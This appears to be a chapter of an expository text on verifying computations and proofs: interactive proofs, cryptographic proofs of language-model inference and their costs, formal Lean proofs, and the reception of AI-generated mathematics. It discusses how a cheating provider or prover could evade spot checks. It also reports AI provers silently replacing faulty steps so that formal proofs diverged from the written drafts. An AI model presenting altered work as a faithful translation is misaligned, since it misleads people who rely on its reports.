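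With three colours instead of two, a colouring still proves "yes". A "no" is sometimes easy to prove, for instance when four nodes are all joined to each other. But some graphs without a three-colouring contain no small obstruction, and nobody knows a type of short certificate that would work for all of them.

There is good reason to think that some "no" answers about three-colouring have no short certificate in any format. Three-colouring is *NP-complete*, so a fast procedure can translate any question in NP into a question about three-colouring with the same answer. If every "no" about three-colouring had a short certificate, then so would every "no" in NP, and NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists think that they are different, although nobody has proved it.

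An answer with no short certificate may still have a long one. One example is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to its variables. Mehlhorn's slides suggest a satisfying assignment as the witness for "yes" and a resolution proof for "no". A resolution proof derives a contradiction from the formula by repeating one simple rule, and a checker can test each step. However, Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of resolution proofs grows exponentially with n for formulas stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no sharing. A person sees at once that this is impossible, so in this case the length comes from the proof format. But solvers have also produced proofs of serious mathematical results that are too long for anyone to read through.

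### Testing a matrix product without a certificate

Sometimes the verifier needs only the answer from the source. Suppose the source multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns C as the product. Multiplying them again by the school method would take n³ multiplications. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster test. The verifier picks a vector r of n random zeros and ones, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. If C = AB, the two are always equal.

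Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the source returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), but Cr is (22, 51), so the verifier rejects C. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the verifier accepts the wrong product. Of the four possible vectors, the verifier detects the error with (0, 1) and (1, 1) but not with (0, 0) or (1, 0).

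The test misses a wrong product at most half the time. Suppose C has a wrong entry in column j. If the other coordinates of r stay fixed, changing the j-th from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides, in the row of the wrong entry, by the size of the error. The difference can't be zero in both cases, so at least half of all vectors expose the mistake. After 20 independent trials, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 1 in 2^20, or less than one in a million.

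Each trial multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes about 3n² steps, so 20 trials take about 60n². That is more than n³ when n is below 60, but for n = 10,000 it is 6 billion steps compared with a trillion.

In the terms of the earlier model, the test has no false rejections, and the verifier can make false acceptances arbitrarily rare. Unlike an audit of a small sample, Freivalds' test catches a single wrong entry among 100 million as easily as a matrix full of them, because every column with a 1 in r contributes to Cr. The bound holds whatever caused the error, even if the source is dishonest, provided that the source doesn't learn r in advance. A source that knew the verifier would use (1, 0) could put anything in the second column undetected.

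### Questioning the source

Random choices are even more useful when the verifier can ask follow-up questions. In an *interactive proof*, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that has little time but can choose questions at random. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

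The main example is the *sum-check protocol*, in which the prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial over all ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1. Take g(x, y) = 2xy + x. Its values are g(0, 0) = 0, g(0, 1) = 0, g(1, 0) = 1 and g(1, 1) = 3, so the sum is 4. A verifier can check this sum without adding up all the values, as follows.

1. The prover claims that the sum is 4. It then adds up g over y = 0 and y = 1 only, leaving x as a variable, and sends the result, 4x.
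2. The verifier puts x = 0 and x = 1 into 4x and gets 0 + 4 = 4, which matches the claim. It then chooses a challenge, x = 3, for which 4x is 12. The prover now has to defend the claim that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = 12.
3. The prover sends g with x fixed at 3, which is 6y + 3.
4. The verifier puts in y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 3 + 9 = 12, as it should. It chooses the challenge y = 5, for which 6y + 3 is 33.
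5. The verifier works out g(3, 5) = 30 + 3 = 33 for itself and accepts.

Suppose instead that the prover claims the sum is 6. It can't send 4x, because 0 + 4 isn't 6, so it might send 4x + 1, which gives 1 + 5. At x = 3 this equals 13, but the true value is 12. The prover now needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 13, so it might send 7y + 3, which gives 3 + 10. At y = 5 this equals 38. The verifier calculates that g(3, 5) is 33 and rejects the claim.

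The prover would have escaped detection if the last challenge had been y = 0, where 7y + 3 and 6y + 3 agree. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so each round has at most one such value. In practice, the verifier therefore draws challenges at random from a large *finite field*, such as the whole numbers modulo a large prime. With a prime near 2^61, a lying prover's chance of escaping detection over both rounds is below one in 10^18. For polynomials of higher degree, the verifier must also limit the degree of what the prover sends, because a polynomial of high enough degree could agree with the true one at many points.

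The protocol saves no work with two variables, but with 30 variables the verifier needs only 30 rounds and one evaluation of g to check a sum of over a billion terms.

Sum-check solves the problem with "no" answers. A logical formula can be written as a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. For example, "x and not y" becomes x(1 − y). The sum of the polynomial over all assignments of zeros and ones to its variables is the number of assignments that make the formula true, so a prover can show that there are none by proving that the sum is 0. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 assignments, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds.

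Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the protocol, and Adi Shamir soon extended it to every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The class contains NP, coNP and questions such as which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. Interactive proofs cannot handle problems outside PSPACE, such as undecidable questions, because a computer with that much memory can work out how well the best possible prover would do against a given verifier. This result, known as IP = PSPACE, is the theoretical starting point for proposals that AI systems debate in front of a human judge.

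Unlike a certificate, an interactive proof is convincing only to the person who chose the challenges. Anyone could check Lu's digits by dividing by them, but someone who reads the record of a sum-check conversation can't tell whether the prover knew the challenges beforehand. The usual remedy is the Fiat–Shamir method, which computes each challenge from the prover's own earlier messages with a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can control the result. The conversation then becomes a document that anyone can check. This method relies on an assumption about the hash function, and a dishonest prover can privately try many versions of its messages until it gets favorable challenges, so designers must leave a margin for that.

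### Proving that a program ran

IP = PSPACE sets no limit on the prover's work, and early protocols needed exponential time. A cloud provider that has to prove y = p(x) can't take that long, and its customer wants to do much less work than running p. Research on *delegated computation* aims at proofs that are practical for both. According to *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them*, this research became promising around 2007, when theorists found protocols that require far less work from the prover.

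The obvious certificate for y = p(x) is a transcript of every intermediate value in the computation, but reading it takes as long as running the program. Checking a few random steps isn't enough, because one false step can change the answer, and a verifier who checks 1,000 steps out of a billion has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

The solution is to spread every error out, as Freivalds' random vector does. The prover rewrites the transcript in a longer form, typically as the values of a polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point, so a transcript with one false step has an encoding that is wrong nearly everywhere, and checking a few random points will reveal the error. The PCP theorem, a result from the 1990s, is the extreme case. It shows that a verifier needs to read only three randomly chosen bits of a suitably encoded proof, and can repeat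 the test for more certainty. A direct implementation would have taken thousands of years to produce and check such proofs.

The encoding is too long to send, so in many systems the prover sends a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that fixes all of the data. The verifier asks about particular positions, and the prover reveals their contents with evidence that they match the fingerprint. Combined with the Fiat–Shamir method, this gives a *succinct* proof, which is far shorter than the computation. Many such proofs are also *zero-knowledge*, meaning they reveal nothing about designated private data, such as the weights of a company's model. Succinct proofs of this kind are convincing only if the prover can't break the cryptography, so their guarantee is weaker than that of sum-check, which holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

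### What it costs to prove a language model's output

A company that sells access to a language model could run a smaller model than the one it advertises, and its customers would struggle to notice. A succinct proof would let them check that the advertised model produced the answer. Most of the model's computation is matrix multiplication, which suits the sum-check protocol because each entry of a matrix product is a sum. For functions that don't reduce well to arithmetic, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

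In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) tested zkLLM, one of the best-known of these systems, on Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. On a consumer graphics card, proving one inference took 388 seconds and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. The proof was about 183 kilobytes.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, timed the same system on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and got 33.6 seconds for a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 47.8 seconds for 2,048. They used a faster data-centre card, but that may not explain a gap of eight times or more, and the two groups may have counted different stages of the work. It seems wise to trust such figures only to an order of magnitude. The same goes for the costs that Xia and colleagues collected from the developers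 of various systems:

| System | What it proves | Time to prove | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens | 803 s | one A100 graphics processor |
| zkGPT | one inference with GPT-2 | 21.8 s | server CPU |
| DeepProve | text generated by GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.34–0.47 s per token | server CPUs |
| VeriLoRA | one step of fine-tuning a model with 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 s | one A100 graphics processor |
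| Attestable | text generated by Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 0.019 s per token | one H100 graphics processor |

The systems differ in security level, number format and input length, so the rows can't be read as a ranking. The Attestable figure is far better than the rest, even though it is for a much larger model, but it comes from a vendor blog post that wasn't peer reviewed. If independent tests confirmed it, generating proofs would no longer be the main obstacle.

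For the others, the overhead remains very large. VeriLoRA's proof takes about a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning step it covers. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, considers FlashProve the most efficient system of its kind and cites its overhead as 71 to 93 times the time a fast server takes to process the prompt.

Xia and colleagues give four reasons for the slowness:

- Graphics processors are built for arithmetic on numbers of 8 or 16 bits, but proofs use finite fields whose elements may have 256.
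- The proof must account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fits on a single card only because it handles one layer at a time.
- The prover has to commit to all that data.
- It also has to move the data in and out of memory.

No single part of the work always takes the most time. In VeriLoRA, opening the commitment to the 7-billion-parameter model's fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048. Opening the commitment to intermediate values took 6.2 seconds with 64 tokens and 54.6 seconds with 2,048.

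Xia and colleagues begin by saying that verification takes little computation, but in their own measurements, checking a VeriLoRA proof took 14–31% as long as producing it. If producing the proof takes a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning step, checking it takes more than a hundred times as long as repeating the step. The proof is therefore useful mainly to receivers who couldn't repeat the step, because they lack the hardware or because the weights are secret.

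Receivers who can accept a weaker guarantee can use methods that need less computation. Anchuri and colleagues propose that the provider commit to every activation, the value each artificial neuron in the network takes. The verifier then follows one random path from the output back to the input and recomputes each neuron on it from the neurons that feed it. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking 12.4 milliseconds, although the proof grew to about 3.4 megabytes. The test distinguished Llama-2-7B from a fine-tuned version of the same model, and none of the forgeries they tried passed.

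However, these were only the attacks they thought of, and the method does not spread errors out. If a cheat changes a single neuron in a layer of N, a random path passes through it with probability at most 1/N. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, that is about one chance in 4,000, whereas Freivalds' test catches a single wrong entry at least half the time. Checking more paths raises the chance of catching the change but makes the proof longer.

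Anchuri and colleagues also describe a method with two competing servers, at least one of which must be honest. If their answers differ, the verifier makes them compare intermediate results, halving the range of steps each time, until it finds a step where they agree on the inputs but not on the result. For a million steps this takes about 20 rounds, and the verifier then has to work out only that step. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that in schemes that rely on such disputes, nobody can treat a result as final until the time for objections has passed.

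Song criticizes full-proof systems such as zkLLM for proving the output of a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic, while companies serve models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. On long texts the two versions can produce different outputs, and then even an honest provider can't produce a proof, which amounts to a false rejection. Song's own system checks random samples of the computation the provider ran, within a tolerance for rounding. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song is an independent researcher, and the measurements are his own.

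### A faithful run can still be wrong

A proof that a language model ran shows only that a specific model produced a specific text from a specific prompt. Like the proof that came with the incorrect invoice, it doesn't show that the text is true. Song lists other things his proofs don't cover, including whether the information a model received from outside tools was true.

Even so, such a proof can be valuable to a receiver who knows how reliable the advertised model is. With the earlier stakes, a gain of 100 or a loss of 500, acting on the answers of a model that is right nine times in ten brings an average gain of 40 per answer (90 − 50). If the provider secretly substitutes a model that is right seven times in ten, acting on its answers brings an average loss of 80 per answer (70 − 150). A proof of execution prevents that loss, but it doesn't help with the one answer in ten that the advertised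 model gets wrong.

### Who checks the checker

Mehlhorn asks in his slides how anyone can be sure the checkers themselves are correct. He writes that his answer until 2011 was "Because they are so simple." The history of one LEDA checker suggests this answer was too optimistic.

*An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a dating service that wants to arrange as many dates as possible, with no client in more than one. Suppose Gil could be paired with Hal, Ian or Jo, any two of Kim, Lee and Max could be paired, and no other pairs are possible. The service can arrange at most two dates. The witness, which proves this, is a label for each client: 1 for Gil, 2 for Kim, Lee and Max, and 0 for the rest. Every possible date involves either the client labelled 1 or two clients labelled 2. Gil can go on only one date, and the three clients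 labelled 2 can form only one pair, so no schedule has more than two dates.

A checker has to test that the labels follow this rule, that the number of dates equals the bound, and that nobody has more than one date. A published version of the checker left out the last test. It would have accepted a schedule in which Gil goes out with both Hal and Ian, since that also makes two dates. Experts on certification wrote this short program and still missed the omission.

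Alkassar and colleagues responded by proving the checker correct. They used an automatic tool to prove that the code accepts exactly the inputs that meet the stated conditions. In Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing proofs that a computer checks, they proved the theorem that such labels rule out a larger schedule. They also had to prove that the lists and arrays in the code correctly represent the graphs in the theorem. *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* (Neumann, Schmidt and Rizkallah, 2013) reports that the group had by then verified checkers for several graph problems, including shortest paths and non-planarity.

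Verifying a checker is much easier than verifying the programs that find the answers, which may run to thousands of lines, and each checker only has to be verified once. The user still has to trust the core of Isabelle, the compiler and the hardware, but many other people rely on the same components and would have reason to report a fault.

McConnell and colleagues also require that the user understand why the witness proves the answer, even when the checker is simple. Anyone can follow the argument about odd cycles, but very few people can follow the argument that 183 kilobytes of field elements establish what a language model computed. Most receivers of such a proof would therefore be trusting cryptographers instead of the provider. Machine-checked proofs also help here. Song reports 28 modules of Lean code that formalise the soundness of his protocol and its verifiers, although those theorems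 still depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions.

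## Computer proofs that are checked but not understood

For most of the history of mathematics, a reader who checked every step of a proof knew that the theorem was true and usually had some idea why. Since 1976, computers have helped to produce proofs that pass every check but that nobody has read from beginning to end. Many mathematicians were dissatisfied even once they were sure that these theorems were true, so checkability was not all they wanted from a proof.

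### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England when he wondered whether four colours are enough for any map if countries that share a border must get different colours.

The usual approach to proving the four colour theorem is to suppose that some maps need five colours and study the smallest one. This map can't contain a country with three or fewer neighbours. If it did, the rest of the map could be coloured with four colours, and the neighbours would use at most three of them, leaving one for that country. Euler's formula implies that every map has a country with at most five neighbours, so only the cases of four and five remain. Alfred Kempe published an argument for both in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found that it fails for five.

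Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, replaced the case of five neighbours with nearly 1,500 larger arrangements of countries. They showed, largely by hand, that a smallest counterexample would contain at least one of these arrangements. A computer took about 1,200 hours to show that it could not contain any of them. Roughly, the program showed that a colouring of the countries around an arrangement either extends inwards or can be altered until it does. The surrounding ring may have 14 countries, which can be coloured in 199,291 ways, even if colourings that differ only by exchanging colours count as one.

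The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. A traditional proof is *surveyable*, meaning that a competent person can read and follow all of it. Tymoczko imagined a community of Martians with a mathematical genius called Simon. After many successes, Simon begins to justify some results only by his word, and the others write "Simon says" in their proofs. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same logical form, so belief in the theorem rested partly on empirical evidence about a machine.

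The comparison with Simon understates the case for the computer proof. The other Martians had only Simon's good record to rely on, because they could not repeat what went on in his head, whereas anyone could write a program to repeat Appel and Haken's calculation. The philosopher Paul Teller made a more general reply in 1980. He argued that people survey a proof to find out whether it is one, but that surveyability is not part of what makes it a proof, so they can use another reliable way of finding out if they have one.

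Later work supported Teller on certainty. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, found a significant error in the part Appel and Haken had done by hand, which they repaired. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a new proof that used their own programs and only 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a computer could check in full, including the parts people had checked by reading.

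### The Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills a larger fraction of space than a grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 300 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data.

*Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees. After several years they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all of the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem".

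99% certainty would be plenty for most purposes, but mathematicians build on each other's theorems. If an argument relies on 100 independent results that are each 99% certain, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%.

Hales responded by starting Flyspeck, a project to write out the entire proof in a form that computers could check. The project finished in August 2014, and the published account has 22 authors. They found errors in the original text, all repairable, and Hales reorganised the argument to simplify it. The formal version removed the referees' remaining doubt about the calculations, but it still consists largely of calculations that no person will follow.

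### Two hundred terabytes

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third, as 3, 4 and 5 do. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that no such colouring exists. The numbers can be coloured this way only up to 7,824.

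The first half has a short certificate, a list of 7,824 colours that a simple program can check against the triples. For the second half, the three turned the question into a logical formula and split it into about a million cases, which a computer with 800 processor cores settled in two days. The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, and reading it at one 3,000-character page a minute would take about 127,000 years. Luís Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp later confirmed the result with a checker they had proved correct. They also proved that the formula expresses the original problem.

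The last step is easy to understand. The square of 7,825 is both 625² + 7,800² and 5,180² + 5,865², so if the first pair is red and the second pair is blue, 7,825 can have neither colour. The proof implies that some such conflict arises in every valid colouring of the smaller numbers, but it gives no reason apart from the cases themselves. The same question for three colours was still open when Heule and his colleagues published their result, and their 200-terabyte proof for two colours gave little indication of how to answer it.

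### What a proof assistant certifies

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. The user supplies a statement and its proof as code, and Lean's kernel accepts or rejects the proof regardless of whether a person or a language model produced it. A formal proof is therefore a certificate, much like the witnesses that LEDA's programs supply.

Writing the code used to be the main obstacle. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated in 2005 that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week, and Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, says the work was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. AI has changed this. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's AI agents found a proof about the equations of fluid motion in about 88 hours, and another model formalised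 and verified it in 17 more.

The kernel's guarantee covers the statement exactly as written, and Lean's conventions sometimes differ from those of ordinary mathematics. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. The formula (n − 1) + 1 = n, which holds in ordinary arithmetic, is therefore false in Lean for n = 0, where the left side equals 1.

### Formal statements that miss their target

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, checked for errors in the formal statements of five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings, including 398 where the computer could prove an error. The variants overlap, so these counts are not error rates.

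Some faulty statements cannot be proved. A problem in the ProverBench collection gives a formula for the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. According to the formula, x + u√3 is always a power of 2 + √3, where u is y − 2x. But x = 1 and y = 4 solve the equation, since 1 + 16 − 1 = 16. Then u is 2, and 1 + 2√3 is about 4.46, which lies between the first power (3.73) and the second (13.93). The formula has x and u swapped.

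Other faults make a statement too easy to prove. An early version of a problem in CombiBench described the period of a sequence with conditions that contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel correctly accepted a trivial proof.

Even the auditors can misjudge a statement. Their first example of a missing hypothesis is a theorem about linear maps that omits the condition that a space is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. The theorem is true without it, because the axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms, guarantees that the required subspace exists in any number of dimensions.

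Proof-checking software can also have faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug, since fixed, that let Lean report success for proofs the kernel had never properly checked. At least three claimed proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on the bug.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection, hosted by Google DeepMind, of 7,559 formal statements, 1,642 of which are open conjectures. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, but the maintainers have still had to correct 291 statements. When they run automated provers on the collection and inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find mistakes in the statements. One of the problems, number 124 on a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős, had an unintended extra hypothesis. Boris Alexeev proved it with Aristotle, an AI prover, and the result still held without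 that hypothesis because the proof didn't use it.

Formalising a question can also improve it. Several attempts to state Erdős Problem 978 in Lean showed that the original wording left out necessary conditions.

People usually write these statements before anyone claims a proof, so an AI company can't adjust them to fit its result. *Formal Conjectures* lists a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem, both announced in 2026, as results that formal proofs confirmed against statements already in the collection.

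### A correct theorem and a different paper

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a statement from the same collection, with only technical changes, so there is good reason to think that the Lean code proves the theorem people meant. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, and OpenAI concluded that it can when a smooth force acts on it. Whether the code also confirms the argument in OpenAI's written paper is a separate question.

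*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written proof with the Lean code and finds that they differ. One lemma in the written proof controls the derivatives of a function using four additional derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere the code proves a different inequality by a different method. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* claims only that the Lean proof gives no assurance that the written proof is right, not that the written proof is wrong.

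A smaller experiment shows how this happens. A chatbot was given a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, although the polynomial equals 1 there. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The only test was whether the code compiled, so the corrected proof could pass where a faithful translation of the mistake would fail.

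*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle formalised in Lean. Aristotle had already formalised all the results when the mathematicians noticed that one of ChatGPT's constructions did not work. Confused, they translated the Lean code back into ordinary language and discovered that Aristotle had replaced the construction with one that worked. The formal proof was valid, but if they had not looked again, they might have published the faulty draft alongside it.

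Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prevent competent readers from comparing one paper with one piece of code, as the three of them did, though they found the work delicate and very slow.

### AI results with and without formal proofs

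In 2025 it was still practical to judge AI proofs by reading them. *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, an article in The Decoder, reports that in July an experimental model solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Three former medallists graded its proofs, which were in ordinary language.

Research problems have far fewer qualified graders. After attempting ten such problems in February 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". One alternative was to formalise results afterwards. A Google DeepMind agent solved Erdős Problem 1051 in December 2025, and the AI system described in *LeanMarathon* (2026) later turned the paper about it into 8,513 lines of Lean.

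By August 2026, formal proofs were being published alongside announcements of results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems, and Willison (2026) noted that the company had published Lean formalisations and claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem. The objections that followed were about credit. Scientific American reported experts' complaints that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Lean cannot detect this because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

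On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others could contain errors.

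The day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

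The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *New Math from OpenAI* that the withdrawn papers were among those without Lean proofs. By itself this is weak evidence for formalisation, because all three withdrawals go back to one mistake, and a single mistake placed at random would probably fall among the 58% of main results that were unformalised. The better reason to expect fewer false theorems among the formalised results is that a wrong sign in a necessary step would have stopped the code from compiling.

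Thezvi also argues that if the model's own checking were poor, mathematicians would have found many more errors by now, since many would love to find one. But they can only find errors in what they read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that if a stranger had emailed him some of these texts, he would probably have deleted them.

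Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about those without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can estimate how often the model produces a convincing proof that is wrong. That estimate matters a great deal for unformalised theorems, though it has no bearing on whether a formalised theorem is true.

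Formal proofs also affect what people choose to read. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes mathematicians who have been trying to follow the Navier–Stokes argument since September and know the effort is worthwhile because of the Lean proof. The same article reports that in late October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so other mathematicians could not check it.

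The October release includes a manuscript claiming that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain strip. The Riemann Hypothesis implies this and more, so the Lean proof of the hypothesis that Alpöge released in November establishes the claim. The claim therefore holds whether or not anyone has read the manuscript, and even if its argument has a gap.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

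In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, not because of the written proof alone. This process tends to expose serious errors. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis concluded that a formal verification could not earn the same trust, because it is so long and dull that nobody would put it through this process.

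Defenders of formal proof answer that the social process misses errors, sometimes for years. Kempe's flawed argument was accepted for eleven years. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, published a false theorem with Mikhail Kapranov in the early 1990s. Carlos Simpson announced an argument against it in 1998, but Voevodsky remained sure of the theorem until 2013. By then he had become a leading advocate of proof assistants.

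De Millo and his colleagues also did not foresee that a community might form around formal proofs. The people who checked Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis scrutinised the statement and the checkers, which are short and used by many other projects, and let the machine check the steps. This seems sensible if the aim is to avoid believing false theorems.

William Thurston, another Fields medallist, described the job of mathematicians in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) as advancing human understanding of mathematics. He believed that the controversy over the four-colour proof arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true as well as to know that it was, and that it had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness.

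Thurston had also seen what happens when a mathematician proves results faster than others can understand them. As a young man he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He wrote them up in a style that few people outside the field could absorb, and within a few years mathematicians were advising each other to stay away because he was "cleaning out" the subject. He thought they were mistaken, since plenty remained to be done. When he moved on to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into helping others understand his way of thinking.

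OpenAI's October release drew similar criticism. The Association for Human Mathematics called the simultaneous publication of more than 700 files a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with the company. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, shared the association's statement, which urged a return to science centred on human understanding. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that, before the release, more than two dozen Fields medallists had warned in an open letter that the rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics.

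Others welcomed the release. Michael Douglas of Harvard said it began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. But Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told a meeting at the Royal Society in October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job. His complaint carries particular weight because he is a prominent user of Lean and clearly doesn't object to formal proof itself.

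Formalising a proof can help people understand it. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help in checking one of his theorems, which he was not entirely sure of. A group led by Johan Commelin formalised the critical part in about six months. Scholze wrote afterwards that when he made the request he had not understood why his argument worked, and that the formalisation had shown him the key idea, which was to replace a difficult problem about real numbers with an easier one about whole numbers. But he learned this by working through the details with other people, and if an AI system does the same work in 17 hours, people may learn nothing from it.

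Mathematicians can build on a theorem even if nobody understands its proof. Helge von Koch proved in 1901 that if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, a standard formula gives the number of primes up to x with an error no larger than about √x · log x. Once the Lean proof passed its checks, that error bound no longer depended on an unproved hypothesis, and mathematicians could use it without reading 17 million lines. The code still needs some upkeep. A reader commenting on Mathematics and Computation's *Formal proofs are not just deduction steps* pointed out that Gonthier's four-colour proof no longer ran on newer versions of Coq, the proof assistant he had used, and volunteers later had to update it.

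When a proof has been checked but not understood, others can build on the statement it proves but not on its method. Many papers assume a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis, which covers a whole family of functions that resemble Riemann's zeta function. A kernel's acceptance of a proof about one function doesn't show whether the argument would work for the others. To find out, somebody has to understand the proof or have a machine look for another one.

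## Whether people can check an answer from the explanation they are shown

People who ask an AI system a question usually get an answer and a paragraph of reasons rather than a Lean proof, and they have to use those reasons to decide whether to accept the answer. Researchers long hoped that such explanations would help people catch an AI's mistakes, but the results of most experiments have been disappointing. In some, people who saw an explanation caught fewer mistakes than people who didn't.

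### A path through a maze

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simple account of why explanations have been disappointing. It argues that when an AI advises and a person decides, an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Here, "helps" means leading to *complementary performance*, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

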